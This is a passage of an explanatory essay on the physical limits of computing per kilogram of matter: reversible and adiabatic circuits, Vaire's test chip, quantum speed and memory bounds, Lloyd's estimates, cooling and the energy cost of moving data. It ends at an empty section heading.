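Norton's objection is that making any step finish at odds of O to 1 takes at least kT ln O of energy. Bennett's *Brownian computer* can keep this energy small at every step but the last, because only the last needs high odds, to stop the machine from drifting back after it reaches the answer. Its parts move at random, as molecules do, and a weak force pushes them slightly more often forwards than backwards. The enzyme that copies genes into RNA works this way. With a push of 0.1 kT per step, the machine takes about eleven steps forwards for every ten back, which is enough to reach the end. Norton's formula also gives about 0.1 kT for odds of 1.1 to 1, so it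 does not rule out such a machine. A Brownian computer is slow, however, and its heat per step approaches zero only as its speed does.

Electronic circuits show the same relation between heat and speed. On a chip, a bit is usually a charge on a small capacitor, formed by a wire and the transistors it leads to. To set the bit to 1, an ordinary circuit abruptly connects this capacitor, with capacitance C, to a supply at voltage V. The supply delivers energy CV². The capacitor stores half of it, and the other half becomes heat in the circuit's resistance, R. When the bit returns to 0, the stored half becomes heat as well.

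*Adiabatic switching* raises the supply voltage gradually instead, over a time t, so that a small, steady current charges the capacitor.

1. A charge of CV has to flow in time t, so the current is CV/t.
2. A current I in a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R.
3. Over the time t, the heat is (CV/t)² × R × t.

This simplifies to

heat = CV² × RC/t

as long as t is much longer than RC. Taking twice as long halves the heat. With a resistance of 10,000 ohms, a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads and a supply of one volt, abrupt charging releases 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Gradual charging over ten nanoseconds releases 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is 500 times less.

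The circuit must also recover the energy in the capacitor, by lowering the supply voltage just as gradually so that the charge flows back. The supply is typically a *resonator*, an electrical circuit in which energy swings back and forth. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* points out that about as much power flows into the logic as in an ordinary chip. The saving comes from the power that flows back, so a wasteful resonator can cancel the benefit of very efficient logic. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, report simulations of a resonator that would lose only about 0.2% of its energy per cycle, although they had tested it only with a simple model of the chip.

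The charge can be recovered only if no information is lost. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool for turning ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, explains that charge can flow back only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit uncomputes the bit. Otherwise the energy in the capacitor becomes heat. Losing a bit in present transistor technology therefore dissipates far more energy than the Landauer bound. The example circuit dissipates 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per lost bit, about 170,000 times the bound.

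### Four times the matter, twice the speed

If a device performs f operations per second, each taking a time 1/f, the energy per operation is cf, where c is a constant that depends on the device. For the circuit above, c is CV² × RC. The power each device draws is then cf², and N devices sharing a power P satisfy

P = Ncf²

so f = √(P/(Nc)), and together they perform

Nf = √(NP/c)

operations per second. At fixed power, four times as many devices give twice the speed. Each device runs half as fast and uses half as much energy per operation, so the same power pays for twice as many operations. The figures below are relative to one kilogram of devices.

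| Mass of devices | Speed of each device | Energy per operation | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 kg | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100 kg | 1/10 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 10,000 kg | 1/100 | 1/100 | 100 |

Each extra kilogram of matter adds less speed than the one before. The second adds 41% of the first one's speed, and the hundred-and-first adds 5%. But the gain never reaches zero, and it requires no extra power. Ordinary hardware that uses a fixed amount of energy per operation gains no speed from more chips once it is using all the available power. So a machine that computes reversibly has a reason to acquire matter even where energy is scarce.

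Hannah Earley rigorously calculated the relation between heat and speed at the University of Cambridge in 2022. She told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed reduces the energy by a factor of four, so twice as many chips do the same work for half the power bill. The factor of four applies to the power each chip draws, while the energy per operation only halves.

The gain depends on splitting the work among many slow devices. That suits AI, which often runs many parts of a computation in parallel. A long chain of steps that each need the previous result would only get slower.

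Suppose the one-kilogram machine contains 10¹³ of the example circuits, roughly what a kilogram of bare chips might hold today. On one kilowatt, each circuit could switch 100 million times a second, giving 10²¹ operations per second, where an operation is one gradual charging of one circuit. This is about 1/350 of the Landauer ceiling for a machine that erases a bit at every step. Reaching that ceiling with the same circuits and the same kilowatt would take 350² times the mass, or about 120 tonnes. Improving the circuits would be more practical, since cutting c by a factor of 100 would make the machine ten times faster without adding mass.

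If one operation in a hundred erased a bit, releasing 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, this machine's speed would fall by four-fifths.

### How leakage ends the gain

A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through. This *leakage* wastes power all the time, so a slower operation loses more energy to it. If each device leaks a power p, the energy per operation is

c/t + pt

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so half the power goes to leakage. Frank and Edwards use the same 50% as the point of greatest efficiency in their model. Slowing down further increases the energy per operation.

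Leakage also limits how much matter is useful. N devices leak Np in total, which leaves P − Np for computing, so the total speed is

√(N(P − Np)/c)

Total speed is greatest when N = P/(2p), where N is the number of circuits, P is the power supply and p is the power each circuit leaks. If each circuit in the one-kilogram machine leaks 10⁻¹² watts, the best mass for a one-kilowatt supply is 50 kilograms, which is only five times as fast as one kilogram. Switching on more circuits than that would make the machine slower. Doubling the power would double both the best mass and the greatest speed, so at that point energy limits the machine again.

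Transistors leak much less at a few kelvins, but then the refrigerator needs power. Electrons also leak by tunneling through the transistors' insulation, and thicker insulation reduces this. The square-root relation for matter is a good approximation only up to the mass at which leakage uses half of the power.

### Frank's case for reversible CMOS

Engineers have worked on these circuits for decades. In 1984, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic for saving energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* counts about a dozen programmes that have since made adiabatic test chips in CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors today. The test chips did not save energy in practice, and ordinary chips were improving so quickly that industry saw no need for an alternative. Michael Frank, who joined one of the programmes at MIT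 as a doctoral student in 1995, left the field for a time, then returned and built a research group at Sandia National Laboratories.

Frank and Edwards (2025) argue in *Industry perspective* that ordinary CMOS has little room left to become more energy efficient. They cite industry roadmaps on which the energy efficiency of logic gates only about doubles over the next dozen years. Adiabatic switching could continue the improvement with the same kind of transistor, because it recovers the signal energy rather than needing to reduce it.

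In 2023 the two modelled how much switching a chip could do per square centimetre within a given power limit. At standard voltages, adiabatic circuits did up to 21 times as much switching as conventional ones. The advantage reached about 100 times when each type ran at its own best voltage, and about 400 times when both ran at the best voltage for adiabatic circuits.

The largest gains came at very low power per chip, where each device runs slowly. This fits the square-root relation, as does the model's finding that, on a logarithmic scale, the speed of adiabatic circuits rose with power half as steeply as that of conventional ones. That finding follows from the heat formula built into the model, so it does not test the relation. Frank and Edwards call their transistor model crude, and they had not yet included tunnelling through the insulation or the overhead of reversible design. According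 to *RENESIS*, that overhead consists of extra signal lines, unwanted outputs and the steps that uncompute them. If it made a circuit ten times larger and busier, most of a hundredfold gain would disappear.

### Vaire's test chip

Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded in 2021 to build reversible chips. Its first chip, Ice River, combines adiabatic logic with a resonator on the same piece of silicon. In an August 2025 test, it drew around 30% less power than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

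According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in the trade publication EE Times, Earley reported an *energy recovery factor* of 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, and 1.77 for a simple bank of capacitors. The chip ran at 500 megahertz and used an older 22-nanometre manufacturing process.

Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the factor as the energy the logic uses in each cycle divided by the energy that becomes heat, so a factor of 1.77 does not mean that the chip got back more energy than it put in. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. The fraction recovered is one minus the inverse of the factor, which gives 29% for the adder, in line with the saving in Science News, and 44% for the capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, which is the 50% in the headline of Clarke's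 *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, written while the company was still waiting for the chip.

The test shows that a CMOS chip can recover energy from working logic, even after losses in its own resonator. But the factor of 1.41 means only 41% more operations per kilowatt, far below the hundredfold gain in the 2023 model. Results at one clock speed also cannot establish whether heat falls as the clock slows, as the formula predicts. The design may explain part of the shortfall. Earley told Clarke that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The second chip was to focus on the logic.

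Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer who has collaborated with Frank's group, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called the result exciting but expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Packing more reversible chips together can make up for their slowness but raises the price, so extra hardware may be worth having on physical grounds and still be too expensive.

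In 2026 Vaire was still at an early stage. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, described a small team with seed funding whose silicon was a proof of concept rather than a commercial product. Vaire's website lists no chip for sale. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review named Earley one of its innovators under 35.

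## How fast a kilogram can compute and how much it can store

A reversible computer can avoid the Landauer bound, but quantum mechanics still limits how quickly any physical system can change. If every step of a computation leads to a clearly readable new state, the maximum speed depends only on the computer's energy. The maximum memory depends on both energy and size. For one kilogram of matter in one litre, the usual estimates are 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second and about 10³¹ bits, though no machine made of ordinary atoms could come near either figure.

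### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Two quantum states are fully distinguishable, or *orthogonal*, if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A bit needs two such states, one for 0 and one for 1. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the time t a system takes to get from one state to another fully distinguishable one satisfies

t ≥ πħ/2E

Here E is the system's average energy above its *ground state*, the state of lowest energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Since ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, the minimum time can also be written as h/(4E).

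A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each of which behaves like a clock hand turning at a rate proportional to its energy. The system reaches a state fully distinguishable from its starting state when the hands, weighted by their shares of the state, cancel out. For a given average energy E, this happens fastest when half the weight is on the ground state, whose hand does not move, and half is on a level with energy 2E. The second hand makes 2E/h turns per second, so after a time h/4E it has made half a turn and points opposite the first.

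The proof that nothing faster is possible, which *Spacetime foam* (2008) condenses into a paragraph, needs only one inequality from trigonometry:

1. After a time t, the hand for a level with energy Eₙ has turned through an angle xₙ = Eₙt/ħ. Its weight is pₙ, and the weights add up to 1.
2. The hands cancel only if the weighted sums of cos xₙ and sin xₙ are both zero.
3. For any angle x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).
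4. Multiply this by pₙ and add up all the levels. The average of xₙ is Et/ħ, so when both sums are zero, 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ).
5. Rearranging gives t ≥ πħ/2E.

Physicists had known a similar limit since 1945, but it used the *spread* of the system's energy instead of the average. A system can have a low average energy and a very large spread, and the older limit would allow such a system to change almost instantly. Margolus and Levitin's limit rules this out. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that a system can reach the limit exactly when its spread equals its average energy, as in the half-and-half state above.

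The theorem concerns the energy a computer contains, which it does not have to use up. To flip bits 3.5 × 10²³ times a second, the Landauer ceiling for the one-kilogram machine, its logic would need to contain only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at any moment. So if the machine erases a bit at every step, its power supply limits its speed long before the theorem does.

Lloyd points out that small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the theorem allows. They are slow because the interaction that flips each bit has very little energy. With 10⁻²⁵ joules, a flip takes at least 1.7 nanoseconds. A modern transistor uses much more energy per operation, about 10⁻¹⁶ joules according to Reilly and Lloyd (2025) in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. That is enough to flip a single quantum bit in 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, but the transistor takes far longer because each operation has to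 move many electrons.

### Lloyd's figure and Bremermann's

Lloyd applied the theorem to a computer that puts its entire mass to use as energy. By E = mc², one kilogram is equivalent to 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, which the example machine's one-kilowatt supply would take 2.8 million years to deliver. The maximum rate is then

2E/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Dividing the energy among more logic gates does not change this total. With N gates, each has 1/N of the energy and runs at 1/N of the speed. Adiabatic circuits, by contrast, do benefit from being used in larger numbers at lower speeds.

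In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a limit of mc²/h, which for one kilogram is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. He started from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he took to mean that energy multiplied by time cannot be less than h. Lloyd notes that critics accused such arguments of misinterpreting the principle. The theorem of Margolus and Levitin avoids this problem, and it also explains the factor of four as two factors of two:

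- **Average or maximum energy.** Bremermann treated mc² as the *maximum* energy. For a long sequence of different states, Margolus and Levitin also get a limit of the maximum energy divided by h. But the average energy in such a sequence can be half the maximum. If mc² is the average, the limit doubles to 2mc²/h.
- **Two states or many.** A system that only switches back and forth between two states can change twice as fast as one that passes through a long sequence of new states. This doubles the limit again, to 4mc²/h.

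Lloyd counts individual bit flips, so he uses the highest rate. If we count distinct states of the whole machine over a long computation instead, the limit is 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ per second.

### How many bits fit in a litre

The maximum number of bits a system can store is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Nobody can calculate that entropy exactly for a kilogram in a litre, because doing so would require a complete theory of particles and gravity. Lloyd estimated it by treating all the energy as thermal radiation.

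1. Radiation at temperature T in a volume V has energy E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³). For 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules in one litre, T is 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin.
2. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin.
3. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10³¹ bits.

Other kinds of particles would add to the entropy, but not by much. Even 10,000 times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold. Spreading the same energy over 10,000 times the volume would also increase it tenfold.

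The machine can't be in a random thermal state while it computes. Entropy here measures how many states it could be in, but to store data it has to be in one particular, known state. Reilly and Lloyd therefore define usable memory as the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, so a memory already full of random bits has no room for a computation.

The *Bekenstein bound*, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, is a more general limit. If a system has energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, then

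S ≤ 2πkRE/(ħc)

and it can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so for one kilogram the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. This is almost 11 orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate. The two figures answer different questions, since the Bekenstein bound holds for any system of that size and energy, whereas Lloyd estimated what known kinds of particles could store.

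Borsten and Kim (2026) argue in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that a black hole reaches the bound exactly, and that a computer could not exceed it by using an unlimited number of particle types. The second argument relies on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity.

### Compressing the machine towards a black hole

At a volume of one litre, Lloyd's machine has to work in a highly parallel way. Each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, and a signal at the speed of light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine. A bit can therefore flip roughly ten billion times before it receives anything from the far side. This design suits problems with many independent parts, but most of the machine would be of little use for a long chain of steps that each depend on the last.

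A smaller machine is better at such chains. Compressing a machine shortens the distance signals have to travel without changing the total number of operations per second, which depends only on its energy. But it also reduces memory. As long as the radiation formula holds, making the machine a tenth as wide cuts its memory by a factor of 5.6. Each remaining bit can then flip 5.6 times as often, and signals cross the machine in a tenth of the time.

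Compression has to stop when the machine becomes a black hole, which for one kilogram happens at a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ meters.

| One kilogram | In one litre | As a black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Bit operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Average time for a bit to flip | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ s | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ s |
| Time for a signal to cross | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ s |

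A signal can cross the black hole in less time than a bit takes to flip. Every bit can influence every other during a single operation, so the computation is entirely serial.

A black hole stores the most information possible for its size, but far less than a larger object of the same mass can. These limits by size and by mass are easy to confuse. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites Lloyd for a maximum of 10¹⁷ bits in a one-kilogram computer. This is roughly his figure for a one-kilogram black hole, and his figure for a kilogram of matter filling one litre is 14 orders of magnitude higher.

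A black hole might also be impossible to use as a computer. Someone would have to encode the program in the matter that forms it and read the answer from the radiation it emits as it evaporates. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most about 10³² operations.

In 2025 Reilly and Lloyd concluded that programming a black hole may be physically intractable. A black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits of memory, so even rare errors would produce more unwanted information than it could hold. To avoid this, a one-kilogram black hole would need an error rate below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per operation. Unscrambling its radiation might also require an impractically large computation.

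### A billion kelvin and perfect control

The figures for the one-litre machine also rely on the extreme assumption that its entire mass becomes usable energy. Ordinary processes such as chemical and nuclear reactions conserve the total number of protons and neutrons and release only a small part of the mass as energy. Lloyd drops this restriction because a black hole could, in principle, form and evaporate inside the machine without conserving that number.

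The machine's memory would be close to a billion kelvin, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Something would have to contain it and control every particle precisely. The machine would also have to radiate away errors, which it could do fast enough only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, roughly the power output of the Sun. With only one kilowatt, the example machine could not come near these limits.

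The figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is an upper limit, though people often mistakenly quote it as a forecast of what computers, or a superintelligence, will eventually achieve. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits. He calculated that reaching them would take 250 years if computing power kept doubling about every two years, and he thought it highly unlikely that the doubling would continue for that long. The 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ figure also counts bit flips, not floating-point operations (FLOP).

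### Does energy have to limit speed?

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that every operation takes the computer to a state fully distinguishable from the previous one. Ordinary computers work this way because their bits must be readable after each step, but quantum computers don't always have to.

Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives a simple example. A *qubit*, or quantum bit, can point in any direction, but a measurement can reliably distinguish only opposite directions. A machine receives a long string of zeros and ones and must name either 0 or 2, choosing a number that is *not* the remainder when the count of ones is divided by 4. If the remainder is 1 or 3, either answer is correct. Each 1 rotates the qubit by a quarter turn. After eight ones, the qubit has made two full turns and points in its original direction, so a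 measurement rules out a remainder of 2 and the machine answers 2.

Each step turns the qubit only halfway to the opposite direction, so it needs half the energy of a full flip in the same time. If the problem uses 2n instead of 4 and n instead of 2, each step needs 1/n of the energy. But nobody can read the count halfway through, and small errors in the angle accumulate. Sinitsyn estimates that a high-quality qubit could process about 10,000 characters before the chance of a wrong answer reached 10%.

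In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) extended this idea to any quantum computation. His design uses one set of qubits for the data and a row of qubits as a clock. The clock contains a single 1 among zeros, and each time the 1 moves forward one place, the next gate acts on the data. Because the clock is quantum, the 1 can be a pulse spread over many places at once, and a broader pulse can have less energy.

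1. For a computation of G gates, prepare a pulse whose width is proportional to G.
2. Add empty steps before the first gate and after the last, so that the pulse starts before any gate has acted and finishes mostly beyond the last one.
3. Let the pulse move along the clock, then measure the result.

However large G is, the whole machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, one before the computation, one during it and one after. The Margolus–Levitin theorem still limits how quickly the machine gets from one of these states to the next, but in that time it can perform any number of gates. In the basic version, doubling G halves the number of gates per second and cuts the energy to a quarter, so the machine performs twice as many gates per second for each joule it contains. In Jordan's worked example, the final measurement gives a completed computation at least 88%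 of the time.

The design uses less energy but more matter, because the basic clock needs about one qubit per step. Jordan also found shorter clocks, but they require interactions among more qubits at once.

He doubts that computing speed is unlimited. His machine can run ever faster at fixed energy only if the interactions between its qubits become stronger as G grows. He leaves open whether any design could avoid this, and whether such a low-energy machine could withstand noise. Speed is also limited by how fast signals travel and how closely qubits can be packed. If a kilogram in one litre held one bit per atom, about 10²⁵ bits, neighbouring bits would be roughly half a nanometre apart. Light takes 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to cover that distance, so the machine could perform at most about 3 × 10⁴² operations per second on pairs of neighbours, however little energy each operation needed. *Quantum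 speed limits* (2017), a review, also reports that a realistic speed limit needs assumptions about density and signal speed as well as energy.

The theorem also assumes that the forces acting on the system stay constant, but real quantum computers usually apply gates with changing control pulses. For such computers, according to *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025), the theorem gives only the minimum energy of an equivalent machine with constant forces. This restriction does not affect Jordan's argument, because the forces in his design are constant.

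The limit can be even stricter for computers that do reach a distinguishable state at every step. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, considered the system that controls when each gate acts. If that system has no special quantum properties, the number of gates it can apply in sequence each second rises only as the square root of power, so four times the power gives twice the speed. Power here means the machine's initial energy divided by a fixed running time. With suitable quantum control, speed can rise almost in proportion to power. These results are theoretical, and the basic model does not include error correction.

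Jordan's construction therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it weakens Lloyd's inference from it. The figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ limits distinguishable bit flips, so it limits the speed of any computer that needs one for each operation.

### A kilogram of ordinary atoms

Lloyd also estimated what a computer could do without converting its atoms into energy. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ nuclei. If each stored a bit, and electrical interactions between nuclei and electrons flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This flip rate is consistent with the theorem, which allows about 10¹⁵ flips per second at the energy of a chemical bond, roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

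This is ten orders of magnitude below his main figure, but it still assumes nearly perfect use of every atom. At one kilowatt and 300 kelvin, the machine could erase only one bit in about every 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Reading all 10²⁵ bits of memory through a single channel carrying 10¹² bits per second would take about 300,000 years. Practical devices also need more than one atom. Markov puts the limit from atomic spacing at one device per nanometre, which would allow about 10²⁴ devices in a litre.

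The engineer Eric Drexler worked out a more specific design in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. It would perform logic mechanically, using tiny rods that slide past or block one another. He estimated that a processor in a cube 400 nanometres wide could carry out about 10⁹ instructions per second on some 60 nanowatts. A computer with a volume of one cubic centimetre, excluding its cooling system, would perform about 10²¹ instructions per second and draw about 100,000 watts. These figures are design calculations, since nobody has built such a computer.

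Drexler's estimates imply about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. Each instruction uses about 35,000 times the Landauer bound, but it also involves many logical operations. The example machine, with its one-kilowatt supply, could perform about 10¹⁹ instructions per second using a hundredth of a cubic centimetre of this hardware. Even at the density of diamond, that much hardware would weigh about 0.04 grams. Running a kilogram of it at full speed would take nearly 30 megawatts.

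## Heat, wiring and distance

A kilogram of Drexler's mechanical computers would draw nearly 30 megawatts at full speed, all of which would turn into heat. Radiating that much heat at 300 kelvin takes about 65,000 square metres of surface. Heat and data movement limit real computers long before they come near Lloyd's figures. Computers produce heat throughout their volume but lose it only through their surface, and moving data takes energy and time.

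### The largest ball that can cool itself

A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin this is 459 watts. Anders Sandberg's *Energy requirements of the singularity* uses this formula to find the largest solid ball that radiation alone can cool. Suppose the ball has radius R and density ρ, and each kilogram produces Φ watts.

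1. The ball produces (4/3)πR³ρΦ watts.
2. Its surface radiates 4πR²σT⁴ watts.
3. The temperature holds steady when the two are equal, which gives R = 3σT⁴/(ρΦ).

The formula assumes that heat spreads easily inside the ball and that the surroundings are very cold. In a room at 300 kelvin, the walls would radiate just as much heat back.

The example machine produces 1,000 watts per kilogram. At a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, R is about 0.7 millimetres. A one-kilogram ball has a radius of 4.9 centimetres, about seventy times too large. It could radiate only 14 watts at 300 kelvin, so it would reach about 870 kelvin and glow a dull red. The same kilogram could stay at 300 kelvin if it were a sheet half a millimetre thick and about a square metre in area.

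In the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg applies the formula to several kinds of hardware. A "Jupiter brain" is a planet-sized computer. He uses a surface temperature of 3,600 kelvin, above which he expects any molecular material to melt. No working circuit could run that hot, so the table also gives the radius at 300 kelvin. Quantum-dot logic, in the last two rows, represents bits by the positions of electrons on tiny semiconductor islands.

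| Hardware | Watts per cubic metre | Largest radius at 300 K | Largest radius at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | 10⁸ | 0.014 mm | 29 cm |
| Example machine | 2 × 10⁶ | 0.7 mm | 14 m |
| Quantum-dot logic | 6.2 × 10⁴ | 2.2 cm | 460 m |
| Human brain tissue | 1.4 × 10⁴ | 10 cm | 2 km |
| Quantum-dot logic at 3% speed | 62 | 22 m | 460 km |

Sandberg points out that running hotter allows far more computation in total. Doubling the temperature makes the largest possible radius 16 times greater and the volume 4,096 times greater. But this gain comes entirely from the extra matter. Erasing a bit takes twice as much energy at twice the temperature, so each kilogram can erase only half as many bits with the same power.

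Slowing down helps more. In reversible circuits, heat per operation falls in proportion to speed, so running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat produced per second to about a thousandth. The ball can then be a thousand times wider, with a billion times as much matter, and compute about 30 million times as fast in total.

### Pumping the heat out

Flowing water removes heat much faster than radiation does. A flow of only 24 millilitres per second can carry away the example machine's kilowatt while warming by 10 kelvin. Water cooling therefore loosens the limit on size a great deal but doesn't remove it, because pipes take up room and every pipe from the interior has to pass through the outer layers.

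Sandberg models this with one equation. Hardware produces P watts per cubic metre, and each square metre of pipe opening carries away X watts. The volume V of hardware inside radius R then grows as

dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X

The first term is the area of each new layer, and the second is the part of that area the pipes need. The pipes need very little of each new layer when the ball is small but nearly all of it when the ball is large, so the hardware in a large ball grows only as R² and its share of the total volume falls as 1/R.

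With X at 100,000 watts per square metre, a ball one kilometre in radius, with its quantum dots running at full speed, would hold about 20 million cubic metres of hardware, or 0.5% of its volume. (The post gives 7.7 million, which does not follow from the equation.) At 3% of full speed, hardware would fill 86% of the ball.

His value for X is probably too low. It is typical of heat crossing a pipe wall, but X should be the rate at which heat flows along the pipe. Water moving at one metre per second and warming by 10 kelvin carries 42 million watts per square metre of pipe opening. At that rate, more than half of the full-speed ball could be hardware, even with return pipes. The scaling remains the same but starts to matter at a larger size, a radius of roughly ten metres for hardware that runs as hot as the example machine.

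On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expects cooling to take up roughly half the volume of future cities full of computers. This is compatible with Sandberg's result if the cities grow sideways, because a flat slab that widens without getting thicker gains surface as fast as volume.

### The energy of moving a bit

Most of the heat in a modern chip comes from moving data. A wire is a capacitor whose capacitance grows with its length, so the CV² that an ordinary circuit draws to set a bit to 1 becomes

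energy = capacitance per millimetre × length × voltage²

The energy needed to send a bit along a wire is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip for running language models, uses a figure of 0.2 picojoules (0.2 × 10⁻¹² joules) per bit per millimetre, which corresponds to a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre at one volt. At that figure, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 70 million times the energy of the Landauer bound, even though it erases nothing.

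Memory is usually much more than a millimetre away. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), fetching a byte from DRAM, a computer's main memory, takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the processor itself. *RPU* cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, the fast DRAM next to many AI processors, or 55 picojoules for a 16-bit number. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) reports that a multiplication and an addition together take 0.1 to 5 picojoules in the logic circuits alone, and puts the energy per operation for a whole processor at 10 to 100 picojoules.

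The energy needed to fetch data greatly reduces what the example machine can do on some tasks. When a language model writes text for a single user, it uses each number it fetches for about one multiplication and one addition. At 55 picojoules per 16-bit number, one kilowatt supports at most 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, about a fortieth of the 1.4 × 10¹⁵ it would support at the H100's rated efficiency. To come close to the rated figure, a chip has to use each number many times, for example by serving many users at once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* shows that typical data-centre chips reach full speed only at about 300 FLOP per byte fetched.

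Engineers have several ways to reduce the energy:

- **Lower voltage.** Markov puts the minimum for transistors at about 0.2 volts, a fifth of common practice in 2014. That would cut the energy of a wire by a factor of 25.
- **Stacked memory.** HBM already consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, with short vertical wires between them. *RPU* proposes a smaller stack with shorter routes, which would need 1.45 picojoules per bit. It would hold only 768 megabytes and cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. Stacking processors the same way would shorten wires too, but it puts more heat under each square centimetre of surface.
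- **Optical links.** Light in a glass fibre does not have to charge the fibre, so the energy goes mainly into converting the signal at each end. If conversion took one picojoule per bit, light would use less energy than a wire at any distance over five millimetres.

None of these figures is a physical minimum. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, notes that sending a bit through a noisy channel requires about kT of energy, and that the receiver need not turn all of it into heat. The energy used to move data is therefore a large engineering problem. Markov reported in 2014 that wires and the circuits that boost their signals used 30% to 60% of the energy in conventional chips.

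### Signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light. Light takes at least 42 milliseconds to cross a machine the size of the Earth, and in those 42 milliseconds a one-gigahertz processor goes through 42 million cycles. Signals in glass fibre take about 50% longer than light to cover the same distance. The one-kilogram ball is about ten centimetres across, so light crosses it in a third of a nanosecond, roughly one cycle of a fast present-day chip.

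Signals on chips travel more slowly than light. Markov explains that copper wires can be fast or densely packed but not both, because thin wires have more resistance. By 2014 a signal could no longer cross a whole chip in one clock cycle.

Signal delay also limits how much parallel computing can help. In a time t, signals can reach a given point only from processors within a distance proportional to t. In a three-dimensional machine, the number of these processors grows as t³, and the operations each can perform grow as t, so at most about t⁴ operations can contribute to the answer. A computation of 10²⁴ steps therefore takes at least as long as about 10⁶ sequential steps, however many processors share the work. In a flat machine the exponent is 3, and the minimum rises to 10⁸ steps. Markov, who credits the result to a 1988 paper by Fisher, considers it one of the few reasonably tight limits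 on computing.

Heat removes the advantage of building a computer in three dimensions instead of two. If every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, a ball-shaped computer's total speed can grow only in proportion to its surface area, as t². The number of operations that can contribute then grows as t³, the same as for a flat machine.

To measure how unified a machine is, Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross it by the time one of its parts takes to change state. The ratio is about 1 for the human brain, whose neurons and signals are both slow, and about 3 for the internet of 1999. A large machine can therefore act as a unit if it is slow enough. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and Sandberg calculates that a similar mind running at human speed could span 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter. At a million times human speed,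 the same mind would have to fit within 30 metres.

A larger or faster mind could still work if it were modular. People react quickly because low-level systems in the brain handle most of the work without waiting for slower, higher-level ones. Sandberg conjectures that much larger minds could add more levels, each slower than the one below. Signals from one part of such a mind would still reach the other parts only after a delay.

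### Sandberg's planet-sized computers

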